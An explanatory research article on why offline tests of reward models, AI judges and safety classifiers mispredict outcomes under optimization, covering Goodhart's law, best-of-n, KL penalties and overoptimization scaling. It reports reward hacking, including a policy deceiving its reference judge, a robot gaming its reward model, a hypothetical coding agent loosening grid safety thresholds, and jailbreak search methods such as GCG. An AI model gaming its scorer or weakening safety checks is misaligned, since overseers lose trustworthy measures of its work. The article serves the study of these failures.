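# Why offline evaluations fail to predict the results of optimizing against them

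## What are these scores, and what does it mean to optimize against them?

Companies that build large language models cannot have people read every output, so they rely on automatic scorers. A scorer is a program, usually a language model itself, that gives a piece of text a number or a verdict. It may rate how helpful an answer is, pick the better of two answers, or flag a request as too dangerous to fulfil. Before using a scorer, developers normally run an offline evaluation, which tests it on a fixed set of examples collected before anyone optimizes against it. Optimizing against a scorer means searching for text that it rates favorably, as a training run does, or a person trying to get a forbidden question past a filter. The offline result is often a poor predictor of how the scorer will perform under that search.

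### Reward models

A reward model scores an answer to a prompt with a single number, and it learns to do this from comparisons between answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following version of GPT-3, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons, each with a winner and a loser.

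The step from pairs to numbers uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability that a person prefers A depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 95% when A leads by three. Training starts from a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a number. For each pair, the training program computes the probability that the formula assigns to the human choice and adjusts the model to raise it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss for one pair as log(1 + exp(r(loser) − r(winner))). The loss is 0.05 if the model ranks the pair correctly by three points, and 3.05 if it ranks the pair wrongly by three points.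 Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities or the loss, so zero has no natural meaning. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

The usual offline test is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as people did. Guessing gives 50%, or 25% on benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 where most questions require picking the one right answer from four. The InstructGPT reward models reached 72.4% on contractors whose comparisons were used in training and 69.6% on other contractors. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have.

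### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade answers. It needs no special training, though some developers add it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) describes three forms still in use: comparing two answers, grading a single answer, and grading an answer with a reference solution. The offline test measures how often the judge agrees with people. In that paper, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, the same rate at which people agreed with each other.

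The same paper found weaknesses that the agreement rate did not reveal. When the researchers swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases, and an early Claude model did so in 23.8%. They also took 23 answers containing lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and the Claude model preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Those judges are long obsolete, but a judge can agree with people on ordinary answers and still have a bias that a search for high scores could exploit.

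Newer judges do well or badly depending on the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found that judges aligned moderately to strongly with experts in many settings, but that alignment varied widely with the task, the grading criteria and the model. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI judges generally picked the same best system as medical specialists but ranked the rest differently. Even the two better-aligned judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, had average correlations with the specialists of only 0.467 and 0.267. That might be good enough for a developer choosing the best system, but training against a judge also requires it to rank mediocre answers correctly.

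The human evidence used to validate a judge can also be weak. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time when comparing research reports, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. These figures come from only ten pairs of reports, and the confidence interval for the judge is 54% to 80%. Of the 49 medical studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 13 used no human evaluators to validate their judge. The most common measure in that review was Cohen's kappa, which corrects the raw agreement rate for matches expected by chance.

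### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier determines whether to block a model's input or output. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic in which one classifier checks the user's input and another checks the model's output token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one) as it appears. The output classifier keeps estimating the probability that the finished text will be harmful, and the system stops the output once the estimate passes a threshold.

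Such a classifier can let harmful text through or refuse harmless text, and moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. An offline evaluation therefore has to report both error rates. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on held-out jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer what it should refuse. The model refused over 95% of these prompts with the classifiers and 14% without them, while refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points.

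Developers often report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of attack attempts that get past the defense. (Some papers count the share of attacked targets, which can be a very different number.) *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) measures it in a typical way, by sending the model 520 harmful requests from a fixed collection, having another classifier label the responses, and dividing the number of unsafe ones by 520. The result depends on how the responses are labeled. The graders in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) include one that counts a success whenever the response contains none of 37 stock refusal phrases, and an AI judge that rates harm from 1 to 5 and counts a success from 3 upwards. A rambling, useless answer can count as a success under the phrase rule but a failure under the AI judge.

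*Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) illustrates how the two error rates depend on each other. It makes each classifier strict enough to stop every jailbreak in the test, then counts how many ordinary requests the classifier refuses. One classifier had missed only 1 of 321 static attacks (attacks fixed before anyone knew the defense under test), but when made strict enough to stop every jailbreak, it refused 100% of the ordinary requests.

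### How a score comes under pressure

The score being optimized is called the proxy score because it stands in for what people actually want. The model that produces the outputs is called the policy. The simplest way to get outputs with a high proxy score is best-of-n, which draws n outputs for the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. This can work surprisingly well. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* mentions that best-of-64 did better than reinforcement learning for WebGPT, a question-answering model that could browse the web.

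Reinforcement learning changes the policy. The policy answers a prompt, the scorer rates the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that highly rated answers become more likely, over and over. Ouyang and colleagues did this with 31,000 prompts. Their basic objective for an answer y to a prompt x was

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability of the answer under the policy in training, and π₀(y|x) is its probability under the policy at the start. The second term fines the policy for drifting away from where it began, and β sets the size of the fine. They added it to limit overoptimization, the stage at which the proxy score still rises while true quality falls.

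AI judges now also provide training rewards, often using a rubric, an explicit list of criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how rubrics began as evaluation tools and became reward signals. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the field is moving from fixed checkers, which work for mathematics and code, to judges that score weighted rubrics where no checkable answer exists. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that the choice of judge in such training meaningfully affects the resulting policy even when the rubric is identical, though it notes that researchers usually treat this choice as a fixed implementation detail.

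An attacker searches over inputs without changing the model. People can do the searching, as when Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to extract answers to ten forbidden questions, with payments of up to $15,000 depending on how far they got. The search can also be automatic. GCG, one of the attacks in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and improves the string step by step, for 100 steps in that paper. An adaptive attack is one designed or searched for against the particular defense being tested.

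To say how hard someone has optimized a policy, researchers use the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original. Take the outputs that the optimized policy produces, ask of each how many times likelier it has become than it was at the start, and average the logarithms of those ratios. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If a rule keeps only outputs from the top 1% by score, each survivor becomes 100 times likelier, and the divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. For best-of-n the standard formula is

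KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Each output has a percentile u under the proxy score, from 0 to 1. The original policy's outputs are spread evenly over that range, while the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected outputs gives the KL divergence from the original policy, log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000.

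Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. It is close to exact when each individual output is so rare that n draws hardly ever repeat one. For a policy that tosses a fair coin, it is far too high when n is large. Best-of-n can at most make the better side certain, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. Any particular long answer is usually rare, so the formula tends to be a good approximation for long answers.

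Because of the logarithm, optimization pressure grows slowly with best-of-n, and ten times as many samples add only about 2.3 nats. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats in settings such as summarization before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples per prompt to reach 10 nats. However, nats are not comparable across methods, because reinforcement learning needs far more of them for the same gain in score. For attackers, the natural measure is the number of attempts.

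### Goodhart's law and the reference score

This worry long predates language models. Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording dates from the 1990s, but the British economist Charles Goodhart put the idea forward in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, where he warned that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when policymakers try to use it for control. An explainer from Lancaster University illustrates the law with wedding rings. A government that wants fewer births might notice that births are linked to ring sales and restrict those sales, but couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

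Goodhart's law is rather loose, since it doesn't specify how much optimization pressure a measure can withstand before it fails, or which of several mechanisms will cause the failure. Finding out requires a second measurement of quality, separate from the proxy and repeated at many levels of pressure. Collecting that many human judgments is expensive.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human judges by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT work instead. They treated its score, called the reference score or often the gold reward, as the true quality of an output. The reference model labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then optimize against a proxy and measure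 the reference score at every point at almost no cost. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, use the same design with newer models. The open-weight OpenAI model gpt-oss-120b supplies the reference scores, and judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters are trained to imitate its scores.

One limitation is that the reference is itself a model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people intend, as when a robotic hand learned from human feedback only to look as if it were grasping a ball. They also point out that reward models correlate with one another. If the proxy and the reference share a flaw, exploiting it looks like an improvement. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained policies that earned high reference scores by deceiving the reference judge. In this respect,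 experiments with a reference score probably understate the damage. Using human evaluators instead doesn't fully solve the problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labelers who trained it, since training rewards the model for exploiting quirks of the labeling.

### A filter that blocks 99.8% of attacks

Even a simple search can optimize against a score. Suppose a company records 1,000 attacks, runs its new filter on them, and finds that it blocks 998. The attack success rate is 0.2% per attempt. An attacker who obtains the same collection and tries the entries in random order will need about 334 tries on average to find one that works. The attacker can then reuse that attack with a 100% success rate, as long as the filter treats the same text the same way. An attacker who already knows which two attacks passed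 can succeed from the first attempt.

The 99.8% figure is correct, and it predicts the share of attacks the filter will stop if future attackers pick from the collection at random and never repeat a success. That may be close enough for careless misuse in bulk. Against an attacker who reuses successful attacks, the more useful result is that two attacks got through. The test also covered only attacks that somebody had already written down.

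## Why can a score that is right on average be wrong where optimization leads?

An offline evaluation measures a scorer's average error over a collection of outputs, often sampled from the starting policy. Optimization then makes high-scoring outputs more common, whether they are good or the scorer overrates them. The result therefore depends on the scorer's error on outputs that may have been almost absent from the test.

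### How optimization reweights errors

The basic reinforcement learning objective, which subtracts a fine for drifting from the starting policy, has an exact solution. The best possible policy gives each answer the probability

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Researchers call this an exponential tilt of the starting policy. With β = 1, an answer that scores five points more than another gains on it by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. Halving β squares that factor, to about 22,000. Real training only approximates the tilted policy, but the formula shows which outputs it will favor.

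Let e(y) be the scorer's error on an answer y, and let the answer's weight w(y) be π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), its probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. The offline test estimates the average of e(y) over the starting policy's outputs. The optimized policy's average error is the average of w(y) · e(y) over the same outputs. The two averages differ because errors and weights are related. Overrating an answer raises its score, and a higher score raises its weight.

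Under best-of-n, no weight can exceed n. If some kind of output makes up a share p of what the starting policy produces, best-of-n can return that kind only when at least one of the n draws contains it, and the chance of that is at most n · p. Best-of-n can therefore multiply the average size of the scorer's errors by at most n. This limit is reassuring when n is 4, but it is almost worthless when n is 1,000.

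### One flaw in 1,000 outputs

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the starting policy's outputs has a flaw, such as an impressive invented source, and that the reward model scores every flawed output above every honest one. It ranks 75% of pairs of honest outputs correctly. A random pair contains exactly one flawed output about 0.2% of the time, so the flaw lowers pairwise accuracy from 75% to 74.85%. A test with 2,000 pairs would include about four such pairs, and its sampling error would be about one percentage point, so nobody would notice the drop.

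Best-of-n returns a flawed output whenever the n draws include one. If each draw has a probability p = 0.1% of being flawed, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 9.5% at n = 100, 63% at n = 1,000 and over 99.99% at n = 10,000. At n = 100, the chance is close to its upper bound of n · p, which is 10%.

The tilted policy behaves similarly. If flawed outputs all score higher than honest ones by the same margin, they make up 2% of the tilted policy's outputs when the margin is 3β, 13% at 5β, 50% at 6.9β and 96% at 10β. The KL divergence from the starting policy can stay small even when the flaw is common. It can be only 2.8 nats for a policy that produces the flaw half the time, and 6.9 nats for one that always produces it. Both are well below the roughly 10 nats that OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs typically reached.

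A flawed output can become more likely even when good answers score higher. According to the tilt formula, as β falls, an output's probability grows as long as its score exceeds the policy's current average. If most outputs are bad and score poorly, a flawed output with a middling score will be above that average, so its probability will grow.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed this with a robot that had to open the middle drawer of several. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%, and most of its other attempts achieved little. Robometer, a reward model that scores a robot's behavior from camera images, looked accurate because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But it scored a success above a wrong-drawer attempt only 53.9% of the time, barely better than chance. Wrong-drawer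 attempts made up about 17% of the failures, so they had little effect on the 85% figure.

Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. When the researchers instead based the reward on the simulator's record of completed tasks, success rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. The flaw also carried over to a physical robot, where the wrong-drawer rate rose from 8.3% to 24.2%. A developer who checked only the reward model's accuracy and the rising success rate would have concluded that the training had worked. Luo and colleagues also used the tilt formula to forecast such failures before training.

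### Noise that has nothing to do with quality

A scorer's errors can also be less systematic. In the simplest model, the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with variance 1. The scorer ranks a pair correctly when the difference in score has the same sign as the difference in quality. These two differences have a correlation of 1/√2, and for normal variables with correlation ρ the chance of matching signs is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Pairwise accuracy is therefore 75%.

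How much of a high score is real? Gao and colleagues give the formula. Of any gain in score, the expected share that reflects quality is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

which is one half here. Best-of-100 picks an output that scores about 3.5 points above average, and its true quality is about 1.8 points above average. The score exaggerates the gain, but true quality still rises with it.

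In this model, the offline test does predict the result of optimization. With a scorer that has 65% pairwise accuracy, the true gain is about 21% of the measured gain, and with 90% accuracy it is about 90%. Gao and colleagues note that this kind of noise can never make true quality fall as the score rises. True quality did fall in their experiments, so something besides this noise must have been involved.

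Even well-behaved noise puts a ceiling on how much optimization can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the quality of each possible answer as an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy based on M comparisons can improve true quality by at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the allowed KL divergence in nats and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. Even if p is 1, 100,000 comparisons cap the gain at 4.9σ, and going beyond 12.2 nats cannot raise that cap. A million comparisons would lift it only to 5.4σ. The assumption of independence is severe, because it means that judging one answer tells the scorer nothing about similar ones.

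### Heavy tails

Replacing the normal noise with noise from a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 0.415 keeps pairwise accuracy at 75%. The Cauchy curve is also bell-shaped, but the chance of exceeding a large value t shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. The table compares the expected gain in true quality from best-of-n, in standard deviations.

| Outputs drawn (n) | True gain with normal noise | True gain with Cauchy noise |
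|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1.77 | below 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | below 0.02 |

The two scorers have the same offline accuracy and do almost equally well at n = 2. At n = 1,000, one is useful, but the one with Cauchy errors is practically worthless. Among 1,000 draws, the largest Cauchy error is typically around 190, while true quality rarely exceeds 3, so best-of-n selects the output with the largest error, and that output is of average quality. A test made of ordinary pairs mostly measures the middle of the noise distribution, but the outcome of heavy selection depends on its tail.

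Score and quality can even be negatively correlated among the top scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same sum of quality and noise and finds that this happens when the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of quality.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that the usual KL penalty does not protect against such noise. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When the scores of the starting policy's outputs are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

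A policy can raise its average score without improving quality by making very rare, very overrated outputs more common. Suppose the noise in the score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so that one output in a billion has noise above 1,000. A policy that raises the share of these outputs to one in a hundred gains about 15 points of average score, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the original policy. True quality doesn't change, because the noise is independent of it. If the noise were normal with variance 1, gaining 15 points through noise alone would require a KL divergence of at least 112 nats.

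Kwa and colleagues also prove that the expected quality of the best policy grows without bound as the penalty weakens, provided that quality and noise are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, although they could search only a minute part of the space of possible sequences. They scored tens of thousands of random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, and most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They then used an automatic attack to search for high-scoring sequences. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

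That leaves independence as the weak assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think that its failure explains the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. In their counterexample, quality is standard normal, and the scorer is exact except on answers within one standard deviation of the average, where it adds unbiased normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. A score of 8 is then far more likely to come from a middling answer with a large positive error than from an excellent one. However strongly one selects for high scores, expected quality levels off at or below one standard deviation above average. This happens even though the noise is light-tailed and the score is right on average at every level of quality.

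### Four ways for a measure to fail

Goodhart's law covers several distinct mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four of them, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart is selection for noise along with quality. A reward model learns from contractors who sometimes click on the wrong answer, so the highest-scoring of 100 answers probably benefited from some luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, but it is also the easiest Goodhart effect to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends applying Bayes' rule, which in the normal example above means treating half of the score's lead as real.

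In extremal Goodhart, selection moves outputs into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a reward model trained on answers of 50 to 400 words, among which the longer ones tended to be better, may keep adding points for length when the policy writes 3,000 words. This happens because the model learned too simple a rule from a limited range. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases where the relationship itself changes, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge was designed for and the gauge reads too low. An offline test can detect either problem only if it includes outputs from the extreme range, and a starting policy rarely writes any.

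Causal Goodhart occurs when someone improves a measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal it was correlated with. Careful writers usually cite sources, so a judge that rewards citations may agree well with experts on existing essays. Training a policy against that judge can add citations without adding care. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a more dangerous hypothetical case, in which a coding agent maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns that the software triggers when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. Records of past operation could show a perfect correlation between few outages and a healthy grid and still not reveal this problem, because nobody in those records was adjusting the thresholds to reduce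 the number of outages.

In adversarial Goodhart, another party with its own aims knows which measure the designer will use. For example, an attacker looks for harmful requests that a safety classifier scores as harmless. Manheim and Garrabrant give a small model in which the attacker's goal and the attacker's chosen measure are uncorrelated over all cases but correlated among the cases the designer selects. The problem would therefore not show up in data from people who weren't trying to beat the classifier.

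### When does low error guarantee a good result?

Regret is the gap in true quality between the best available policy and the one that optimization produces. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret. For example, if the reward model overrates outputs with the rare flaw above by 10 points and is exact on everything else, its average error is only 0.01 points, but its average error is 10 points on a policy that always produces the flaw.

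Low average error does limit regret under some conditions. Suppose a scorer has an average absolute error of ε, and compare its pick with a perfect scorer's pick from the same n outputs. The imperfect scorer scores its own pick at least as high as the perfect pick, so its pick can be truly worse by at most the sum of its errors on the two outputs. Best-of-n raises the average error on each pick to at most nε, so the regret is at most 2nε. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.08 points at n = 4 and 20 points at n = 1,000.

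Without a limit on optimization, the corresponding bound is 2ε/p, where p is the probability of the rarest output under the distribution that the test sampled from. A small enough error therefore guarantees low regret if the test distribution covers every possible output. This guarantee doesn't help with language models, because p is too small. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ different answers of 100 tokens, so the rarest answer has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁵⁰.

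A more practical guarantee limits how unequal the weights can become. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (w − 1)² over the starting policy's outputs, and it punishes very large weights much more heavily than the KL divergence does. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, optimization can raise the average error by at most

√(chi-squared divergence) × (standard deviation of the error under the starting policy)

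For best-of-1,000, the square root is about 22. In the rare-flaw example, the standard deviation of the error is 0.32 points, so the bound on the rise is 7.1 points. The actual rise is 6.3, so the bound is fairly tight.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases a training method on this divergence. The paper calls a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the starting policy produces. In its traffic simulator, for example, average car speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. The correlation broke down under optimization in all of the paper's test environments, and the trained policy was worse than the starting one. The paper proves that subtracting a chi-squared penalty from the proxy gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation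 allows a weaker penalty. In experiments that included language model training, this penalty often achieved higher true reward than a KL penalty and depended less on the exact setting.

The developer still has to estimate the correlation or the spread of errors from a sample, which can miss rare flaws. If one output in 1,000 is flawed, a sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no flawed ones. With such a sample, the developer would estimate the error as zero and conclude that no penalty was necessary.

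### Can any proxy be safe to optimize?

One response is to look for a proxy that optimization cannot exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. They show that if the policy can be any mixture of actions, and neither reward is constant, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does.

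Even when a reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, a change in policy can raise the average score and lower the average true quality. Suppose three answers have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0, and a reward model scores them 2, 1.5 and 0. A policy that gives the best answer 60% of the time and the worst answer 40% of the time averages 1.2 on both true quality and score. Switching to a policy that always gives the middle answer raises the score to 1.5 but lowers the true quality to 1. This can happen because an average depends on the sizes of the gaps between answers as well as their order.

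The theorem concerns what could happen, so a particular training run may still end well. In the three-answer example, a run that reached the maximum score would end with the best answer. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, and they restrict their analysis to environments with finitely many states and actions. The result also changes if the policy must come from a finite list. In their example of a robot that cleans any combination of three equally important rooms, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

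*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to study how often a hackable proxy does harm. It represents each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in which reward increases. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how different the two reward functions are.

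Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle is less than 90 degrees and the policy starts inside the solid, true reward rises at first. Eventually the policy hits a face and can't continue straight, so it slides along the face in whatever direction still increases the proxy. That direction may lower true reward. The policy turns again at each new face, and true reward may start to fall after any of these turns. A smaller initial angle makes a fall less likely.

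Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, using proxies made by blending the true reward with a random one. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That frequency depends on how they generated the proxies, so it doesn't apply to language models, but it shows that an imperfect proxy often causes no decline.

They also derived a rule that stops training once the proxy gain per unit of distance moved falls below a threshold, which depends on an assumed upper limit on the angle. The rule prevented every decline in their experiments. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to prevent a decline for every possible true reward within that limit. If the real angle is larger than the developer assumed, the rule is no longer guaranteed to prevent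 a decline.

Marklund and colleagues consider the far end of the scale, an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes its proxy without any limit. They ask how many bits of information about the true reward the proxy must contain for the result to be acceptable. Their reference points are a policy that knows nothing and an agent that expertly pursues an unrelated goal. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot maximizing a random reward might rearrange the world. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold somewhere between these two, and they prove that avoiding catastrophe requires at least

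(1/a) · D(V ‖ v)

bits. V is the threshold, v is roughly the value of expertly pursuing an unrelated goal, and D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with those probabilities. The quantity a is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome has the highest such chance. It matters because the proxy has to identify an acceptable outcome in whatever environment the agent faces.

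With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and a equal to one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. A human comparison of two answers supplies at most one bit, so 100,000 comparisons would fall short, but collecting enough is feasible. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the amount could be much larger for a coding agent, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

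The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that the true reward depends only on outcomes and that each outcome's reward is independent of the others, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about a slightly different blackout. Marklund and colleagues relax the independence assumption by letting similar outcomes within a group share the same reward, but rewards are still independent across groups. They also assume that whether the agent can reach an outcome is unrelated to how good it is. Real reward models generalize across similar cases, and nobody knows how much that reduces the requirement.

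They also prove a result about weaker optimization, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits are available, some proxy within that budget, optimized at some level of pressure, does better than the best uninformed policy. This requires only that some of the uninformed policies that look equally good are in fact better than others. The proof shows that such a level of pressure exists but doesn't locate it for a particular reward model.

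## How does true quality change as optimization increases?

To find the best level of optimization pressure for a particular reward model, researchers have to keep measuring true quality as the pressure rises.

### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments of this kind in 2022. They labeled each comparison by which answer their 6-billion-parameter reference model scored higher, so the labels contained no random mistakes. They trained proxies on up to 90,000 comparisons and kept another 10,000 to measure validation loss, the usual training loss computed on pairs that a proxy hasn't trained on. They then optimized against each proxy, mostly with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and scaled the scores so that a true gain of 1 is one standard deviation of the reference scores.

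As optimization pressure rose, the average proxy score kept climbing, while the average reference score climbed at first and later fell. This pattern appears only in averages over many prompts. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", the correct answer. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The reference model scored the tornado at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48. Best-of-30,000 returned a definition of a pothole, and the reference model, which stood in for true quality, wrongly scored it at 0.55, above the sponge.

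### Two formulas for the curve

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the average reference score well. They use d, the square root of the KL divergence, because for small changes the divergence grows with the square of the distance a policy has moved. The true gain is

d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n

d · (α − β · log d) for reinforcement learning

In both formulas, α determines the early rise and β the later decline. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty weight, also written β in earlier formulas.) Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization reaches outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on.

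For example, a best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25 has slope 1 − 0.5d, so it peaks at d = 2 (4 nats, or n of about 150), where the true gain is 1. The gain falls to zero at d = 4 (16 nats), but reaching that point would take about 24 million samples per prompt. With this proxy, a developer who overshoots mostly wastes computing power, since best-of-1,000 still delivers 95% of the peak gain and best-of-10 already delivers 83%.

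For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at e times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Because of the exponential, a small error in β moves the peak a lot. If α/β is 3, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 55 nats, but increasing β by 10% moves it to about 32.

The researchers found these formulas by trying several, and the one for reinforcement learning can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula, however, correctly predicted results well beyond the data used to choose it. The researchers chose it using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still held when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). True quality under heavy optimization is therefore predictable in at least one setting, but the prediction relied on reference scores measured under lighter optimization, not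 on a test on fixed examples.

### What would an offline score have to reveal?

Testing a reward model on pairs is much like running best-of-2, since the model picks one output from two. Best-of-2 is at d = 0.44, close to the start of the curve, and a measurement at that single point can't determine both α and β. The table applies the best-of-n formula to two hypothetical proxies that are equally good at choosing between two outputs.

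| Outputs drawn (n) | True gain, α = 1 and β = 0.25 | True gain, α = 1.1 and β = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | −0.16 |

At n = 1,000, the outputs one proxy picks are close to the best it achieves, while those the other picks are worse than the starting policy's. To tell the two proxies apart beforehand, a developer would need reference judgments of the outputs each one picks from many draws. Each proxy picks different outputs, so one fixed collection of outputs can't be used to evaluate them all.

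An offline score could still predict β indirectly if proxies with the same score tended to have the same curve. Gao and colleagues tested this by varying the proxy's size and amount of training data. They found what they call weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss were equally robust to optimization at n = 1,000. The conditions favored an offline score, because all the proxies shared an architecture and a source of labels.

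In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that a much smaller difference is enough to make the prediction fail. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data. This produced 25 reward models with nearly identical accuracy for each task and size. At 770 million parameters, for example, accuracy on pairs of summaries averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

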